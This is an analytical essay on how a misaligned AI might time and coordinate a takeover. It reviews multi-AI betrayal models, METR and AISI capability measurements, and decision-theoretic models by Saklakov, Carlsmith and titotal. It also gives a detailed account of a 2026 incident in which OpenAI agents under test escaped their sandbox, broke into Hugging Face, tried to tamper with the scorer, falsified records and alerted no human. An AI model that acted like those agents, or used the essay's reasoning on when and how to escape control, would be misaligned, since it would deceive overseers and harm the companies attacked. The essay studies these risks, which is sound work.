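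A delay of about a year would give the defenders Buterin describes a little more time, but hardly enough to refit the world's buildings. To create more time, Kokotajlo's group later proposed *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

### One AI or many

The race ending requires only two powerful AIs to reach an agreement. If there were dozens with different goals, they might obstruct one another. The blogger titotal has argued that they would fight, because an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips is a threat to one that wants to fill it with pencils. Even a new version of the same AI is a threat if its developers have changed its goals.

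In titotal's simple model, an AI's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs that would then compete for control. Suppose there is only one AI at first, with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. If that chance doubles every year while the number of contenders grows by half, the AI's overall chance rises to about 5.6% after six years, so it has reason to wait. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls every year, to about 0.2% after six, so it should attack at once even though it will almost certainly lose. titotal thinks the second case is more realistic and expects early attempts, sabotage between AIs, and AIs informing on one another, which would give humans a great deal of warning.

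According to titotal, alliances would be unstable because whoever betrays the others first gains an advantage. In titotal's example, two AIs get 50 points each if both wait. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker gets 51 and the victim 10, and if both attack, they get 20 each. Each AI scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 points instead of 50.

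However, this result depends on a one-point advantage from betraying a waiting partner. If that betrayal were worth 40 instead of 51, each AI would do better to wait if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to wait too. The AIs in *AI 2027* change the payoffs in a similar way. They design Consensus-1 together, and the two countries gradually switch their computers over to it under inspection. An AI that broke the agreement when the switch was 30% complete would have to fight the converted part of its own side as well as the whole of the other side. This arrangement takes great skill, because each AI has to be sure that the new design will do what they agreed.

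Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the number of AIs makes much difference to the outcome. Their own story has a single leading AI, partly because the politics of several factions would have distracted readers and partly because they expect one AI to pull ahead. They argue that two very similar AIs might have very different effects, just as a nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 more but explodes if each produces 1.02. If many AIs advance together instead, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the group to carry out much the same plan and leave nothing for humans.

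titotal's picture fits a world with many AIs of similar strength that can't control what their successors will want and can't check one another's promises. Yudkowsky and Soares's fits one with a few AIs that can do both. Agent-4 solves the problem of successors by building Agent-5, so new versions stop being rivals. And two AIs that want different things needn't fight to the death if they can divide what they win. To an AI that values every paperclip equally, half the universe is worth as much as an even chance of all of it, and a war would destroy some of the prize.

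A large conspiracy is also harder to keep secret. If each member had an independent 5% chance of giving the plan away, two AIs would keep it secret 90% of the time, ten AIs 60% of the time, and thirty only 21%. The AIs would have better odds than this if they were very alike. Demski thinks they might be, arguing that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data. Such similarity would hurt the defenders, though. If four companies each had an independent 50% chance of building a trustworthy AI, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. If all four used the same method, and it worked either for all of them or for none, the chance would stay at 50%.

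An AI that informed on other AIs would also need humans to believe it and to offer it something it wanted. A commenter on Buterin's essay suggested that one AI might prefer a deal with humans for 80% of all future resources to a three-way split with its rivals. Another replied that humans couldn't enforce the deal or check that the AI was keeping it. People might also struggle to tell an honest informer from an AI that was framing a competitor. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 does report evidence against Agent-4, but the committee votes to keep using Agent-4.

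## What AI agents did in 2026: long tasks and the Hugging Face break-in

The AIs in *AI 2027* follow one plan for years. No AI that researchers had tested by 2026 could do that, but there was good evidence about shorter efforts by AI agents. Agents are language models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Researchers had measured how long a task these agents could finish, and how often. Then, in July 2026, several hundred agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers without anyone asking them to.

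### Success half the time and success nearly always

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this method. METR has an agent try the tasks, then fits a curve that estimates its chance of success at any task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended.

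In January 2026, METR estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of three and a half minutes and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of about three and a half hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR has also revised shorter estimates. Its figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes before METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

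A 50% chance of success is far below the near-certainty that some writers expect of a takeover plan. Consider a hypothetical agent that completes 16-hour tasks 50% of the time and 4-hour tasks 80% of the time. On the kind of curve METR uses, its odds of success on a task of *t* hours are 16 to *t*. It should complete a one-hour task 94% of the time, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

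METR publishes no 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, so the ten minutes above is a calculation rather than a measurement. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. In the example, the 99% horizon would have to double between six and seven times to reach 16 hours. That would take nearly four years if it doubled every seven months, the average since 2019, or a little over two years if it doubled every four months, a pace that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described as possible for 2024.

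Retrying helps less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had an independent 50% chance of success, allowing three attempts at every task would raise overall success from 50% to about 63%. It would rise to 88% if that were true of all the tasks. The tasks GPT-5 always fails have something like a shared cause of failure, which repetition doesn't remove.

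METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They mainly involve software, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks. METR expects their horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, and nobody has measured their horizon for winning over a government.

### Thirty-two steps and no defenders

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which is closer to a plan with stages. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in six of ten in May.

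If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a 96.3% chance of success at each step, since 0.963^32 is about 0.30. A 60% chance of finishing would mean 98.4% per step, and a 99% chance would mean 99.97%. On these assumptions, the AI would have cut its failure rate per step by a little more than half between April and May, and would still have to cut it about fiftyfold to finish 99% of the time.

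Ten attempts are very few, though. An AI with a constant 45% chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so luck could explain much of the apparent improvement. Even ten successes out of ten wouldn't show that an AI almost always succeeds, because one with a 74% chance would do that well about one time in twenty.

Real steps aren't independent, and some are much harder than others. If every failure came at the same one of the 32 steps, the AI would need only one new skill to go from 30% to near-certainty. An AI may also retry a step until it works, or overlook something early on that it needs much later. The per-step figures therefore show how demanding 99% is, but they can't be used to predict when an AI will reach it.

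AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the AI faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a defended network, each failed attempt might expose the attacker. This danger limited Sable's plan even with unlimited fallbacks.

### The message board

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did have defenders when AI agents attacked it. The agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks are impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

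In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks, each in its own sealed environment. All of them could fetch software from one shared internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the service to leave a request for ideas where other agents might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

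Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards turned off.

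The agents reached the internet through weaknesses in the shared service. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed, and early the next morning it extracted private data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents abandoned their tasks to join in. About 700 took part altogether, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours. OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

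METR's horizons apply to an agent working alone, but work on the board could continue after the agents that began it had stopped. Ten hours after the board opened, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it its notes, and the new agent became the main organiser. While active, it gave out about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that took them passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

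Some agents gave up their own tasks to help the group learn how the scoring program worked. The program ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and ended its run, so agents near the end of their allowance set traps that would send back information afterward. Others recruited agents and pressured the reluctant ones. One agent with a very large allowance left wrote "Sacrifice rational" before agreeing to end its run early.

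Zvi Mowshowitz identified cooperation among copies as one of the "hard steps" in the Sable story. In July, agents cooperated easily, though nobody had told them to. However, OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an official tool, and the agents had similar tasks and the same aim, so they had little to disagree about.

The agents still got in each other's way. They had rules for holding shared files and vetoing risky actions, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite a hold. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one then trusted a signature without checking it. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much this coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

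### A mistake they all shared

Most of the agents were trying to get a passing score on a task they couldn't do. Within hours of the board opening, they had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task. Any of them could have passed by submitting it that first night. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, a check OpenAI wasn't running. Hundreds of agents then spent days working on ways to fake a legitimate solution or tamper with the scoring.

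The agents had three main approaches, with many variations, all addressing a problem that didn't exist. Having 1,200 agents gave little protection against this mistake, because nearly all were copies of one model and relied on the same paper. Sable's copies could make the same kind of mistake.

The two reports differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The two accounts are compatible, since an AI classifier tagged 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in the records of other agents. The investigators had no time to check the tags closely. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who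 similarly thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents completed the steps in the break-in, but by 13 July they had found no general way past the scorer and little at Hugging Face that helped. OpenAI's statement that they "successfully completed" their objectives is true only of the break-in steps.

Nothing in either report suggests that any agent expected the break-in to give it lasting control over humans, so it was not a takeover attempt. However, the classifier tagged 66 of the 100 agents as wanting credentials or shared equipment for general use, and an AI with larger aims would start by collecting the same things. The agents got them by following up whatever they happened to find, whereas a takeover plan has to set the purpose of each stage in advance. The incident is therefore much better evidence of improvisation than of planning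 on that scale. It is also evidence against Foreknowledge, at least for these models, because they could not tell that they had already solved their own problem.

OpenAI traces the agents' persistence to their training. Some training runs rewarded agents for getting past a broken task by probing the computers around them, and this probing became more common over one run. During the test, the more reasoning an agent did, the more likely it was to end up on the board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there.

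OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. It has since built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. This result is more reassuring about OpenAI's products than about unreleased models inside the company, where the takeover in *AI 2027* begins.

### No agent told a human

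Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but most of them carried on. One stayed out of it for that reason, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher asking for access to data. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

This bears on whether a large conspiracy of AIs could keep a secret. The earlier example assumed that each AI had a 5% chance of giving the plan away. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,200 agents would have done so. The rate seems much too high for near-identical copies with the same aim. However, the agents had no obvious way to report the plan, and nobody had offered them anything for doing so. The incident also didn't test titotal's prediction that AIs would inform on one another, because that prediction concerns AIs with conflicting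 goals.

The agents made little effort to hide from people. They often looked for ways around automatic security checks, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent falsified the record of what it had done. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments in which the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving humans, and they kept their discussions in more or less readable English on OpenAI's own servers. An AI preparing a treacherous turn would have had to behave very differently.

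### Discovery and shutdown

OpenAI staff had seen parts of this before. Agents in training began leaving one another notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of them that month. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to a test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the service out, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders wiped the service and closed the weaknesses they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day.

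Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The company admits that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the managers responsible for incidents had not understood what the message board meant. The agents were not hiding, yet the pattern became clear only after a break-in at another company. This fits Mowshowitz's guess that people would suspect something and do little about it fairly well, though the people here thought they were watching a test.

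Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort real alarms from noise, and it locked the agents out on 13 July. By then the attack was already fading. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but do not know which. The agents had no fallback because they all ran on OpenAI's machines. Because of the shutdown, Hugging Face never had to defend against the whole group for long, and nobody can say how much further the attack would have got.

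Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI found out on 20 July that they were its own, while looking into an alarm about agents inside its systems. The files those agents had stored elsewhere included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI stopped the test and went public the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

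The alarm that exposed the connection came from a second group of agents, running on a different unreleased model. On 19 July they had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. What the first agents left was therefore still usable after they had stopped running, even by agents on a different model. Cleaning up after a real takeover attempt would mean finding everything similar that the AI had left behind, as well as any hidden copies of the AI. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, some weeks before it announced a wider pause.

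Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she personally considers the incident a major warning shot and that it might be the last one we get. People who expect humanity to learn from early failures in time can cite it, and OpenAI did respond with new security measures. But these agents wrote down what they were doing, and a more careful AI might give no warning.

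Hugging Face needed AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Vitalik Buterin hopes that defenders will have capable AIs under their own control, as Hugging Face did in this case.

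The investigators at OpenAI had no such independent helper. They had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often sided with the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't say explicitly that an agent had given malicious code an innocent label in order to deceive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

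## Models of when an AI would act: now, later or never

The agents that broke into Hugging Face followed up each opening as soon as they found it, but an AI planning a takeover would have to decide when to act. If it acts before it is strong enough, it will probably fail, and if it waits, its developers may replace it first. Several writers have built models of this decision. The models are too simple to predict when an AI would act, but they show how the risk of waiting affects the kind of plan it would accept.

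### An AI that always wins

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reduces the choice to four numbers. Time is divided into equal periods, and the AI earns a reward *r* in each period it keeps running. It values a reward one period away at a fraction *d* of the same reward now, and a reward two periods away at *d*². While humans are in control, there is a chance *h* in each period that they shut the AI down for good, after which it earns nothing. The AI can end that risk by taking over, which Saklakov calls confrontation, but it then takes a one-off loss *C*.

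An AI that never confronts anyone can expect a total reward of

*r* / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*)).

Each later reward shrinks twice, once because it is distant and once because the AI may not be there to collect it. An AI that confronts humans immediately can expect

*dr* / (1 − *d*) − *C*.

It gives up the first period's reward and pays the cost, but then collects a reward in every period for ever.

For an AI with a discount factor *d* of 0.99, a reward of 1 per period and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth 50.25 and a takeover is worth 99 before costs. It should therefore confront humans if the cost is below 48.75. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, should do so only if the cost is below about 3.7. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 should leave humans alone even if a takeover is free and the chance of shutdown is 50% per period,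 because the takeover would use up the only period it cares much about.

Saklakov concludes that a capable, misaligned AI with long-term goals will confront humans by default. He relies partly on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most possible goals in a broad class of simple environments. But by his own figures, an AI that has a reason to avoid shutdown may not have enough reason to fight. Even the patient AI should accept the risk of shutdown if a takeover would reduce its payoff by 50.

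Saklakov's conclusion also depends on the assumption that every takeover succeeds. He acknowledges this, explaining that he has in mind an AI that can reliably overpower humans. He therefore assumes that a near-certain plan exists and that the AI knows it, the claims called Plan and Foreknowledge at the start.

### How good the plan has to be

Removing the assumption takes one more number, the success probability *p*. The calculation that follows extends Saklakov's model and does not appear in his paper. Suppose that an AI whose attempt fails earns nothing afterwards. It should then act now, rather than never, if

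*p* × *dr* / (1 − *d*) − *C* > *r* / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*)).

The table applies this to an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that can attempt a takeover at no cost. In the last column, the AI also earns twice as much per period once it is in control.

| Shutdown risk per period | Value of never acting | Success probability needed | Needed if takeover doubles the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% | 46% |
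| 1% | 50.3 | 51% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% | 5% |

The less likely humans are to shut an AI down, the more reliable a takeover plan must be before the AI should act on it. If the risk of shutdown is 10% per period, the AI should act even on a plan that fails nine times out of ten. If the risk is below about 0.01% per period, it should not act even on a plan that is certain to work, because the takeover uses up one period's reward, which is more than the AI would gain by removing the risk of shutdown.

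Saklakov doesn't say how long a period is, so a 1% risk of shutdown per period could mean 1% a year or, if a period is a week, 41% a year. The AI's patience matters as much as the risk. If the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the success probability needed at 1% risk drops from 51% to 9%, because the AI cares about a much longer future and is unlikely to see most of it if it stays under human control.

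In the original model, oddly, taking over the world gains the AI nothing except safety. The last column corrects for this, since most stories about misaligned AI assume it wants resources that people would never give it. If control increased the AI's reward tenfold, a 9% chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt, even at the lowest risk in the table.

Saklakov then considers how humans would respond. If the AI has something to gain from a takeover and both sides know it, people who trust the AI will lose, so they should shut it down first. Peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by confronting humans. People also have to believe this, since they might otherwise attack a harmless AI they wrongly suspected. Saklakov warns that checking an AI's incentives exactly may take more computation than anyone has.

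He keeps the chance of shutdown fixed throughout, though he notes that it would in effect be higher for an AI expecting an attack. If the chance can rise, human suspicion could backfire. Suppose the AI in the table has a plan with a 40% chance of success. With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, it leaves humans alone. If they become nervous and start shutting down AIs like it at a rate of 10% per period, it should attack immediately. A gradual shutdown gives it a reason to attack and time to do so, whereas a complete shutdown on the first day would have given it no time to respond.

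### Satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and fear of failure

In Saklakov's model, the peaceful option is worth the AI's usual reward for as long as humans let it run. Carlsmith gives a fuller account in a later version of his 2024 framework, where four attitudes decide whether the AI would rather seize power or accept the peaceful option. Satisfaction is how much the AI likes the peaceful option, and ambition is how much it wants the power. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get the power, and failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

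Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal, and live in another country under a false name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values her present life at 30, the money and exile at 70, and failure at −10, and that her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of success. By the expected-value rule, she would need a 67% chance of success to try it, so she stays honest. Without scruples she would need only 50%, which is the chance she has, so she might choose either. If she kept her scruples but hated her job and valued her present life at 10, a 33% chance would be enough to tempt her.

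Developers can influence an AI's motives, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or what it can do, which he calls option control. He thinks people who work on AI safety focus too much on the extremes, such as an AI they could trust with any amount of power, or security that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies, by contrast, prevent crime by combining weaker measures, such as making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

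If success is made uncertain in Saklakov's model, training and security together can deter an AI that neither would deter alone. Take the patient AI with a 1% shutdown risk and a plan that has an 80% chance of success. If training gives it a moderate dislike of seizing power, equivalent to a penalty of 20, it needs a 71% chance to act, so it still acts. If better security instead cuts its chance to 60%, it also acts, because without the dislike it needs only 51%. With both measures, it has a 60% chance but needs 71%, so it doesn't attempt a takeover. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one for which a takeover carries an enormous penalty, but a modest penalty may be enough if the plan is also less likely to work.

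This is much less comforting if the AI is very strong. Carlsmith points out that an AI with many easy routes to power can look for one that its inhibitions don't rule out. For instance, an AI that had learned not to lie might find a way to take power without saying anything it considered a lie.

The philosopher Carl Shulman made a similar argument about weaker AIs in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, is less dangerous because it is less likely to win and has less reason to fight when it could cooperate. The second reason disappears if peace offers the AI almost nothing. Trade is one way to make peace worth more to it.

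### Waiting for better odds

In Saklakov's model, an AI acts at once or never, because nothing improves while it waits. He concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable over time. Most accounts of takeover assume that the AI would become more capable, either because its developers keep improving it or because it gathers resources.

The simplest case has one period of waiting. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance next year, and that it cares only about whether it eventually succeeds. If there is a 40% chance that its developers replace it during the year, waiting gives it a 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, chance of success, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting gives it only a 24% chance, so it acts now. The two choices are equally good when the chance of replacement is 50%.

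In general, an AI of this kind should wait if the risk of waiting is less than

1 − (success probability now) / (success probability later).

An AI whose chances would double from 1% to 2% should therefore tolerate the same 50% risk as one whose chances would double from 30% to 60%. An AI whose chances are already high should tolerate much less. It should accept a risk of up to about 9% to go from 90% to 99%, and only about 1% to go from 98% to 99%.

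This matters for plans that are supposed to be nearly certain. Suppose an AI starts with a 30% chance of success and its chance of failure halves every year, so its chance of success is 65% after one year and about 83% after two. The table shows when it should act.

| Risk of waiting per year | Best time to act | Success probability at that time | Chance of winning overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | After 6 years | 99% | 93% |
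| 5% | After 3 years | 91% | 78% |
| 10% | After 2 years | 83% | 67% |
| 30% | After 1 year | 65% | 46% |
| 60% | Immediately | 30% | 30% |

Of these AIs, only the one facing the least risk waits for a 99% chance of success. The AIs in *AI 2027* can wait for such odds because they have arranged for their successors to share their goals. Even an AI that could make a near-certain plan would often do better to act on a worse one if it expected its developers to replace it before the better plan was ready.

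Frequent replacement also appears to help humans in the table, since the AI's overall chance of winning falls from 93% to 30% as the risk rises. In the earlier example, however, raising the shutdown risk led an AI to attack when it would otherwise have kept the peace. The results differ because the AI in this table gets nothing from peace and will attack sooner or later whatever people do, so hurrying it makes it attack with a worse plan. An AI content with its position might never attack, and raising the shutdown risk could give it a reason to. Developers who can't tell which kind of AI they have will find it hard to know whether replacing it every few months makes them safer.

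### When waiting changes the goal

An AI can also lose by waiting if it survives but its goals change. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a forum post, considers an AI in training that has a goal meaningless to humans and is clever enough to hide it. Further training might change that goal by accident. Its developers might also change it on purpose, or abandon the model for reasons unrelated to its behavior, such as a better model elsewhere or a boardroom dispute. People may not care if one meaningless goal replaces another, but this would be a disaster for the AI.

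The post suggests that the AI would compare the rate of "goal decay" with the rate at which its odds improve to find the best time to act. The earlier calculation can include goal decay. Suppose waiting a year would raise the AI's chance of success from 30% to 60%, but training during that year would change its goals. If the AI thinks a victory by its later self would be worth 80% as much as a victory now, it should wait. If it thinks that victory would be worth only 40% as much, it should act now, just as it would if it had a 60% chance of being switched off.

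Gradual changes to an AI's goals could also lead it to wait too long. Suppose each year's training changes the AI so little that it loses only 5% by waiting, judged by its goals at the time. It might accept that loss ten years in a row and end up with goals the original AI would have considered worthless. An AI that foresaw this could not rely on its later selves to stop waiting at the right point, which would give it another reason to act early.

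An AI might instead be able to protect its goals by steering its own training, which people in the field call "gradient hacking". If it learns to do this before it learns to take over, it can let its developers make it more capable and wait in relative safety. If not, the first AI able to attempt a takeover will be in a hurry. In the post's scenario, this AI could be below human level at many tasks and far above it at others, with many of the odd weaknesses of present language models. Such an AI might be much easier to stop than a superintelligence.

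Accidents beyond the AI's control, such as the collapse of its developer, probably pose a smaller yearly risk than training does, but they are harder for it to avoid. They therefore limit how long it can wait for the last few percentage points of certainty. By the rule above, a 2% yearly risk is enough to stop an AI from waiting a year to go from 98% to 99% certainty.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the first dangerous AI would reason so carefully. One expected some AIs to try to break out too early and others to wait too long. A second thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational overall. The first replied that an AI could understand the world very well and still reason badly about its own future selves, because nothing in its training had tested that. The July agents lend the first reader some support, since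 they were skilled enough to break into a company but didn't notice that they could already pass the test they were trying to cheat on.

### The least careful AI goes first

If AIs differ in how well they judge their chances, the first to attack is likely to be one that judges them badly. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) names this idea after a player in a well-known video of an online game who charges at monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

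titotal imagines a thousand AIs that secretly want to take over. Each guesses how many years it must prepare to have an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten, and the guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two years, so most of the AIs are about right. But the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest guess. In repeated simulations, the most common time for it was about 3.8 years.

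In this model, each AI has an even chance of guessing too low and attacking too early, so the result depends on the number of AIs. The chance that none attacks too early is one in eight with three AIs and about one in a thousand with ten. With a thousand, it is practically certain that at least one will.

In a second simulation, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. The preparation time an AI needs falls from ten years for the first to one year for the last. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from an AI that should have waited 7.6 years longer. The weaker AIs are released first, and they are also worse at judging when to begin.

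titotal did find a version in which the AIs win. In it, developers release AIs over fifty years, and the first ones would need a hundred years of preparation. Even their overconfident guesses are so long that a later, better AI is ready before any of them attack. When titotal cut the hundred years to seventy, a premature attack came first again. The AIs therefore do best if early ones can see that a takeover is hopeless for them and progress afterwards is fast. titotal also accepts that the argument fails if one AI goes from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight, but considers that extremely unlikely.

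Another blogger reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation. He pictures the first AI to seriously attempt a takeover as a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual resources. It would be good at anything it could practise with quick feedback, such as influencing public opinion, and much worse at fighting a war. It might believe claims it had read that a superintelligence could easily invent decisive weapons. He notes that, in people, capability isn't strongly correlated with knowing how reliable one's own predictions are. He puts the chance of something like this at more than 10%, with outcomes ranging from a useful warning to a lifeless Earth.

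A weakness of the simulations is that they treat each AI's error as independent. Many real AIs would be copies or close variants of one another, so they would tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that all thousand AIs share an error with a standard deviation of 1.9 years, and each adds an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.6 years. The overall spread is still about two years, but the first attack now comes after about eight years on average, and the chance that no AI attacks too early rises from almost zero to about 15%. If the shared error is towards optimism, many AIs may attack within a short time of one another, which would be a much more dangerous warning than a single AI attacking too early.

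The model also doesn't cover how a premature attack would turn out. If an AI's chance of victory rose steadily from zero to 80% over the ten years, an attack after 3.8 years would have about a 30% chance of success, so humanity would get its warning in only about 70% of cases.

An AI could allow for its own uncertainty by waiting until it felt almost certain. titotal replies that some AIs wouldn't be so cautious, and that one that maximised expected value might accept a one-in-a-million chance at a large enough prize. It would do so only if its peaceful alternative were worth less than a millionth of the prize, assuming failure is worth nothing. A more ordinary reason to act early is that the AI expects something better to replace it. An early attack might also lead AIs still in hiding to attack, because they would expect a crackdown. In the extended version of Saklakov's model, likewise,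 a jump in shutdown risk from 1% to 10% makes many plans worth trying that weren't before.

AIs might not make premature takeover attempts even if AI improves gradually. In an online exchange from the time of the language model GPT-3, one participant distinguished the ability to take over from the abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would succeed. If the last two develop first, no AI will try until it is likely to win, so the first attempt will probably succeed. Mutinous sailors similarly keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so a captain may never see a weak mutiny before a strong one.

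The argument is sound if those abilities arrive in that order, but there is some reason to doubt that they will. Developers train AIs on tasks with answers they can check, and an AI can't practise judging its chances against the whole world, though it can more easily practise deception. An AI that could hide well but judged its chances badly would give no sign of this until it launched a premature attempt.

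### What a failed attempt would teach

titotal expects premature attacks to frighten people into strict controls or even a ban on AI development, and would find it absurd if humanity survived several attempts at world conquest and carried on as before. The 9/11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades. If people reacted as strongly to a failed AI takeover, nobody might ever build the AI that could succeed.

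In their book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Will there be warning shots?* with "Maybe." They accept that weak AIs will misbehave, and they list many cases in which AIs already have. But they claim that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." In their view, an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it at the last moment, so any disaster people survived would almost certainly have come from a much weaker system.

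People might learn the wrong lesson from a disaster involving AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to build a better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they could say that it had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to escape attempts as these become slightly more competent each year, so that the attempts no longer seem remarkable by the time one works.

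Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, made worse by the pure oxygen in the cabin. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft and had very nearly built one that worked. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

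The July break-in is a partial test of this. OpenAI traced the agents' persistence to their training, a better diagnosis than Yudkowsky and Soares would lead one to expect. But the diagnosis doesn't show how the persistence works inside the model or whether other habits like it remain. OpenAI staff had also overlooked earlier incidents of the same kind, which fits the prediction that people get used to small incidents.

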